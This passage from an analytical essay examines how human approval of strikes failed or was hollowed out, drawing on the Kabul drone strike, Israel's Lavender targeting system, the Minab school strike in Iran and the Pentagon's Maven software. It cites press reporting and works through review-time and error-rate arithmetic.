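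KTVZ's *Air Force review of Kabul strike that killed 10 civilians* reports that Said found evidence of a child at the site about two minutes before the launch, but that the strike cell, the team controlling the attack, could not see it at the time. Someone who had spotted the child would have had a strong reason to hold fire, although a child's presence would not have shown that Ahmadi was harmless. Said also thought that better communication between the decision-makers and those supporting them might have raised more doubts, but The Truth International reports his view that it might not have prevented the strike.

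Said warned against applying his findings to all long-distance drone strikes. Coffee or Die's *‘Evidence of a Child’ Visible 2 Minutes Before Kabul Drone Strike* reports that he considered this one self-defence against an apparently imminent threat, and that other strikes usually allow more time for planning. Even so, the cell had far longer to decide than the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado, and it spent much of that time gathering support for an identification that was wrong from the start.

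### A person whose job is to object

Said's main remedy was a "red team" in the strike cell, someone assigned to challenge the identification. In Air Force Times' *Watchdog finds no misconduct in mistaken Afghan airstrike*, he imagines this person pointing out that behaviour that looks sinister "could also be very benign". The challenger would have to ask what an innocent driver would do differently, and so what the drone should look for next. The cell would have to do more than answer a prompt to confirm the target, which it could have done honestly but wrongly. The challenger would need access to the original video and enough standing to delay a commander.

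Operational commanders were still studying the proposal when Said presented it. The Pentagon's Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response Action Plan included the idea in August 2022, calling for red teams and other measures against cognitive bias. No public record appears to show a strike cell using a red team in a real attack.

In 2025, according to ProPublica, the Pentagon ended the programme that was supposed to put the plan into practice. *Hegseth’s War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments* (Turse, 2026) reports that the department cut key staff who worked on protecting civilians, scrapped a database of records and developed an AI assistant to speed up the work. *Pentagon Slashed Civilian Harm Reduction Staff and Is Instead Using AI* (Zhang, 2026) reports that the team at Central Command, which runs US operations in the Middle East, fell from ten people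 to one. So even if red teams were in use somewhere, few specialists remained to support them when the war with Iran began.

### Twenty seconds per person

By one account, officers in the war in Gaza approved attacks on people whom software had already labelled, whereas in Kabul the people watching the target had formed the wrong belief themselves. In April 2024 the Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham reported in +972 Magazine and Local Call that the Israeli army had used a system called Lavender to mark as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. His sources were six anonymous Israeli intelligence officers who said they had worked with such systems during the war. One described spending about 20 seconds on each person before approving an attack, and said that the human added nothing except a stamp of approval.

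These officers said the main check was whether the person was a man, because the armed groups have almost no women in their military wings. That check can catch an error such as a phone that has passed from a militant to his wife or sister, but it can't establish whether a man is a fighter, a police officer or somebody with the same name as a fighter. The officers also said the army knew from a sample that Lavender was wrong in about 10 per cent of cases. If that rate held for the whole list, about 3,700 people were on it by mistake, and an approver who only listened for a man's voice would have missed the error for nearly all the men among them.

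The army denied using AI to identify militants or to predict who might be one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and said that analysts must examine each target independently. This directly contradicts the officers' account of what the software does. The two accounts of how targets were approved could both be accurate, since the army described its rule and the officers described how they had applied it in the first weeks of the war. The army has not published logs of how long analysts spent on each file, which would settle much of the dispute.

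The 20-second figure comes from a few people's memories, so it isn't a reliable average for the whole army. If it is roughly right, the officers didn't have time to read the intelligence on each person and could not have discovered most errors during approval. Redesigning the approval button would not have given them that time. At 20 seconds per name, one officer could approve all 37,000 names in about 206 hours, or roughly five weeks of ordinary work.

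### The school at Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war on Iran, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in the southern city of Minab. Airwars (2026), a group that records civilian casualties, counts at least 157 dead, most of them children, and at least 95 wounded. Iranian state media reported that 168 children and 14 adults were killed.

The evidence points strongly to a US strike. ProPublica reports that the research group Bellingcat authenticated a video of a Tomahawk cruise missile hitting a site next to the school, and the United States is the only party to the war known to have Tomahawks. President Trump blamed Iran. But The New York Times (2026) reports that by 11 March, a US military investigation had preliminarily concluded that the United States was responsible and that outdated targeting data might have caused the error. Publicly, the US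 military has said only that the attack "correlated" with its strikes on a base of Iran's Revolutionary Guards.

The school stood on land that had once belonged to the base. The Washington Post (2026) found from satellite images that the school got its own entrance between mid-2015 and early 2016, and that an outdoor play area appears on Google Earth as early as 2017. US databases continued to list the site as a Revolutionary Guards facility. *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike* (Chennamkulath, 2026) summarises a Bloomberg investigation in which officials said some analysts had noticed the changes. Nobody had entered them in the main database used for targeting.

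In a July letter to the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, Senator Tim Kaine (2026) cited reports that one analyst had questioned the site's classification as early as 2019. By his account, the military nevertheless continued to revalidate the site as a legitimate target. Revalidation is a confirmation step, and reviewers seem to have carried it out more than once. It could not reveal the error if each reviewer compared the target with the same outdated record, and the past approvals may have made the classification look better supported than it was.

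CNN reports that critical databases carried alerts that the intelligence on possible targets was severely out of date, and that senior commanders bypassed the alerts and approved the strikes anyway. Two of its sources said the commanders did this for "expediency", in the rush to supply targets at the start of the war. According to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals*, the alerts were part of the platform the military uses to develop targets.

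If these reports are right, the approvers could have discovered that something was wrong. The alerts would not have identified the building as a school, but they gave a reason to look at a recent image, which would have shown a playground. Commanders in Kabul and on the ridge in Khowst had no comparable warning. Delay would also have carried less risk than in air defence, because a building can't move or attack while someone checks it. In a surprise attack, commanders may need to hit many sites at once, before the enemy can move people and weapons out of them. This is a good reason to prepare the target list early, but it hardly justifies keeping a site on the list when the evidence is years old.

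Commanders have the strongest reasons to dismiss an alert at the start of a war, so an alert they can dismiss in bulk is a weak safeguard then. A stricter step would have kept each outdated target off the strike list until a named person had examined a recent image of it. Like the warfarin block in Philadelphia, this step would have delayed some justified actions, and commanders would probably have demanded a way to override it.

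### What remains disputed about Minab

The main dispute is over how much AI contributed. In March, Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* cited sources who blamed people for the error. The officials in Bloomberg's account listed heavy reliance on AI-enabled systems among the causes, along with outdated intelligence, a wrong classification and compressed timelines. These accounts can be reconciled. People failed to update the record, and no public evidence suggests that software first classified the school as a military site. But software that quickly turns old records into lists of targets gives people less opportunity to notice a bad record.

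It is also unclear when the school was added to the target list for this war. Newswav's *Old intelligence and AI?* relays reporting that officials added hundreds of sites to lists of potential targets in the weeks before the attack, and that nobody has established whether the school was among them. Reviewers had little time to check the school if it was a late addition, but plenty if it had been listed for years, as Kaine's letter suggests.

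The legal question is also unresolved. In September, a UN mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed war crimes in Iran (Lotz, 2026, *UN mission finds reasonable grounds to believe U.S. committed war crimes*). Hegseth had alleged in March that Iran was using schools to launch attacks. Experts told The Washington Post that a school does not become a legitimate target because it is next to, or even inside, a military compound.

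The Pentagon has released very little information. A US official told the Associated Press (2026) that the military had evidence almost immediately that the school's site had been hit. Investigators sent their findings to Central Command in April, and an official quoted in Egypt Independent attributed the later delay to failures that went back years and needed further examination. Kaine asked for answers by 14 August, including what formal procedure analysts have for reporting doubts about a target. In late November, O'Connor wrote in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) that the Pentagon had still not published its findings. Most of what the public knows about the approval therefore comes from anonymous officials, some of whom may be protecting themselves or their agencies.

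On 16 September the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, a body of the US House of Representatives, held a hearing in Washington on military AI and human rights. Anna Mysyshyn, a Ukrainian researcher on AI governance, told the commission, "The approval button alone does not demonstrate the control" (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). She said the person making the final decision often lacks the information, time or ability to challenge a system's recommendation. She also questioned whether someone supervising several systems could spot a wrong recommendation fast enough to stop it.

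Mysyshyn based this on Ukraine, where she said AI had cut some decisions from hours to minutes. Her view is expert opinion about approval in general and does not establish what the approvers of the Minab strike saw. Judging by the published reports, their case fits her description only in part, because they had a warning and the power to act on it but lacked the time, or were unwilling to take it.

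### What volume does to approval

The opening attack on Iran was unusually large. According to O'Connor, US and Israeli forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and 13,000 in the first month. In that attack, the United States used the Maven Smart System, the Palantir targeting software whose approval prompts soldiers have tried out on phones and tablets. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) cites senior officials who said Maven identified the most important targets and helped choose the weapons. ARI's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) cites press reports that the military also used Anthropic's Claude, a large language model, through Maven.

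A thousand targets in 24 hours is one every 86 seconds across the whole campaign. That pace does not measure how long any one person spent on a target, because many people worked at the same time and, according to Kaine, the first strikes came from lists drawn up in advance. An analyst might have spent a day on a target months before the war. The useful figure is the staff time available per target, which the Pentagon has not published.

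If ten people each review targets for 12 hours a day, they have a total of 7,200 minutes of review time per day.

| Targets per day | Minutes of review per target |
|---|---|
| 60 | 120 |
| 430, the average pace of the first month in Iran | 17 |
| 1,000 | 7 |

If finding a recent satellite image and comparing it with the old record takes 15 minutes, the team can do this for every target at the first two rates, but not at 1,000 a day, however careful its members are. At that rate, they will either skip the comparison for most targets or replace it with something quicker, such as checking that the coordinates match the database, which the mistaken target at Minab would have passed.

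More strikes also mean more mistakes that a review does not catch. If 1 per cent of the labels in a database are wrong, a campaign that attacks 100 sites will hit about one wrong site, and one that attacks 13,000 will hit about 130. Software that halved the error rate but allowed ten times as many strikes would still produce five times as many mistaken attacks. Semafor similarly warns that automation could, in the worst case, make deadly errors on a large scale.

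Research on automation bias suggests that reviewers may also be less likely to check a target after a long run of correct ones. A mistaken target arrives with the same format, label and prompt as the others. Steven Feldstein, a former US State Department official, told O'Connor that operators have an "exceedingly small" window in which to review each package of intelligence, and that "mistakes will be made".

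Commanders could keep the review time per target constant by adding reviewers as the target list grows. If ten people can give two hours to each of 60 targets a day, a campaign of 1,000 strikes a day would need 167 people to do the same. Central Command instead made cuts to its civilian-harm team, although that team was only one of the groups that might have examined a target.

### Whether AI frees time for checking

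The military replies that AI can make checking better as well as faster. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, said in March that AI tools let leaders "cut through the noise" and make smarter decisions faster than the enemy can react. If software can gather in a minute the information that used to take an analyst an hour, the analyst can spend the rest of that hour looking for reasons not to strike. The United States made much the same argument in Geneva in 2018.

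If software cut the hypothetical team's routine review to five minutes per target, 1,000 targets would take 5,000 minutes and leave 2,200, enough for an extra 15 minutes on about 145 targets, such as those with old intelligence or with a school on a public map. The team would benefit only if the software picked out the right targets for a second look and commanders did not use the saved time to add more targets to the list.

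The cases give little reason to assume that the second condition holds. According to the officers, Lavender saved analysts a great deal of time, which the army used to approve more people as targets. Feldstein says that armed forces currently deploy these systems mainly to generate as many high-value targets as possible. In Iran, the pace was so high that by July Cooper was telling the White House that the target list was mostly exhausted, according to Axios reporting that O'Connor cites.

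Extra time would not have been enough in every case. The strike cell in Kabul had eight hours, during which it became more confident in a false belief. Software might have helped there by checking the video for children while the humans watched the car, or by listing innocent explanations for what the driver did. On the ridge in Khowst, it might have warned that the machine-gunners were about to fire towards other Rangers, provided it had accurate positions for them. In both cases, new evidence or an alternative explanation would have helped much more than the time saved.

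Minab is the strongest case for automated target checks, because the contradicting evidence was already public. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* reports that some targeting specialists hope automatic comparison with services such as Google Maps could flag anomalies for a person to review. Central Command has since moved in that direction. According to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026), which summarises Bloomberg's reporting, the military and Palantir made dozens of changes to Maven after the strike. The software can now re-examine the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies and help analysts judge whether a building is civilian. The military also strengthened its procedures for refreshing planned targets before anyone authorises a strike.

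These changes add evidence that the old record lacked. But Maven still can't correct the military's master databases, so a wrong entry can reappear on the next list unless a person fixes it there. Flags also help only if commanders act on them, and commanders reportedly didn't act on the alerts they had in February.

AI can also introduce errors. Maven identified objects correctly about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 84 per cent for human analysts, according to Pentagon figures published in 2024 and cited by Air Force Times. In conditions such as bad weather, Maven was correct less than 30 per cent of the time. Those figures are old, and the software has probably improved. They also measure object recognition in images, which was not the problem at Minab. *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026) describes an incident from the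 spring in which an intelligence report made with AI wrongly claimed that a Chinese ship was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. The US military had begun to plan a response. An approver who received only the finished report would have had little reason to doubt it.

Larry Lewis, a former adviser to the US government on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that such harm often came from "false assumptions that go unchallenged", and that AI that only copies existing tasks can speed up such errors. Lewis thinks armed forces rarely get software that helps protect civilians because they rarely ask for it. He also thinks they can't tell whether a tool makes things better or worse unless they check the results afterwards. For the new version of Maven, Central Command could start by counting how often a flag leads someone to remove a target and how often a commander strikes a flagged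 target anyway. It does not appear to have published either number.
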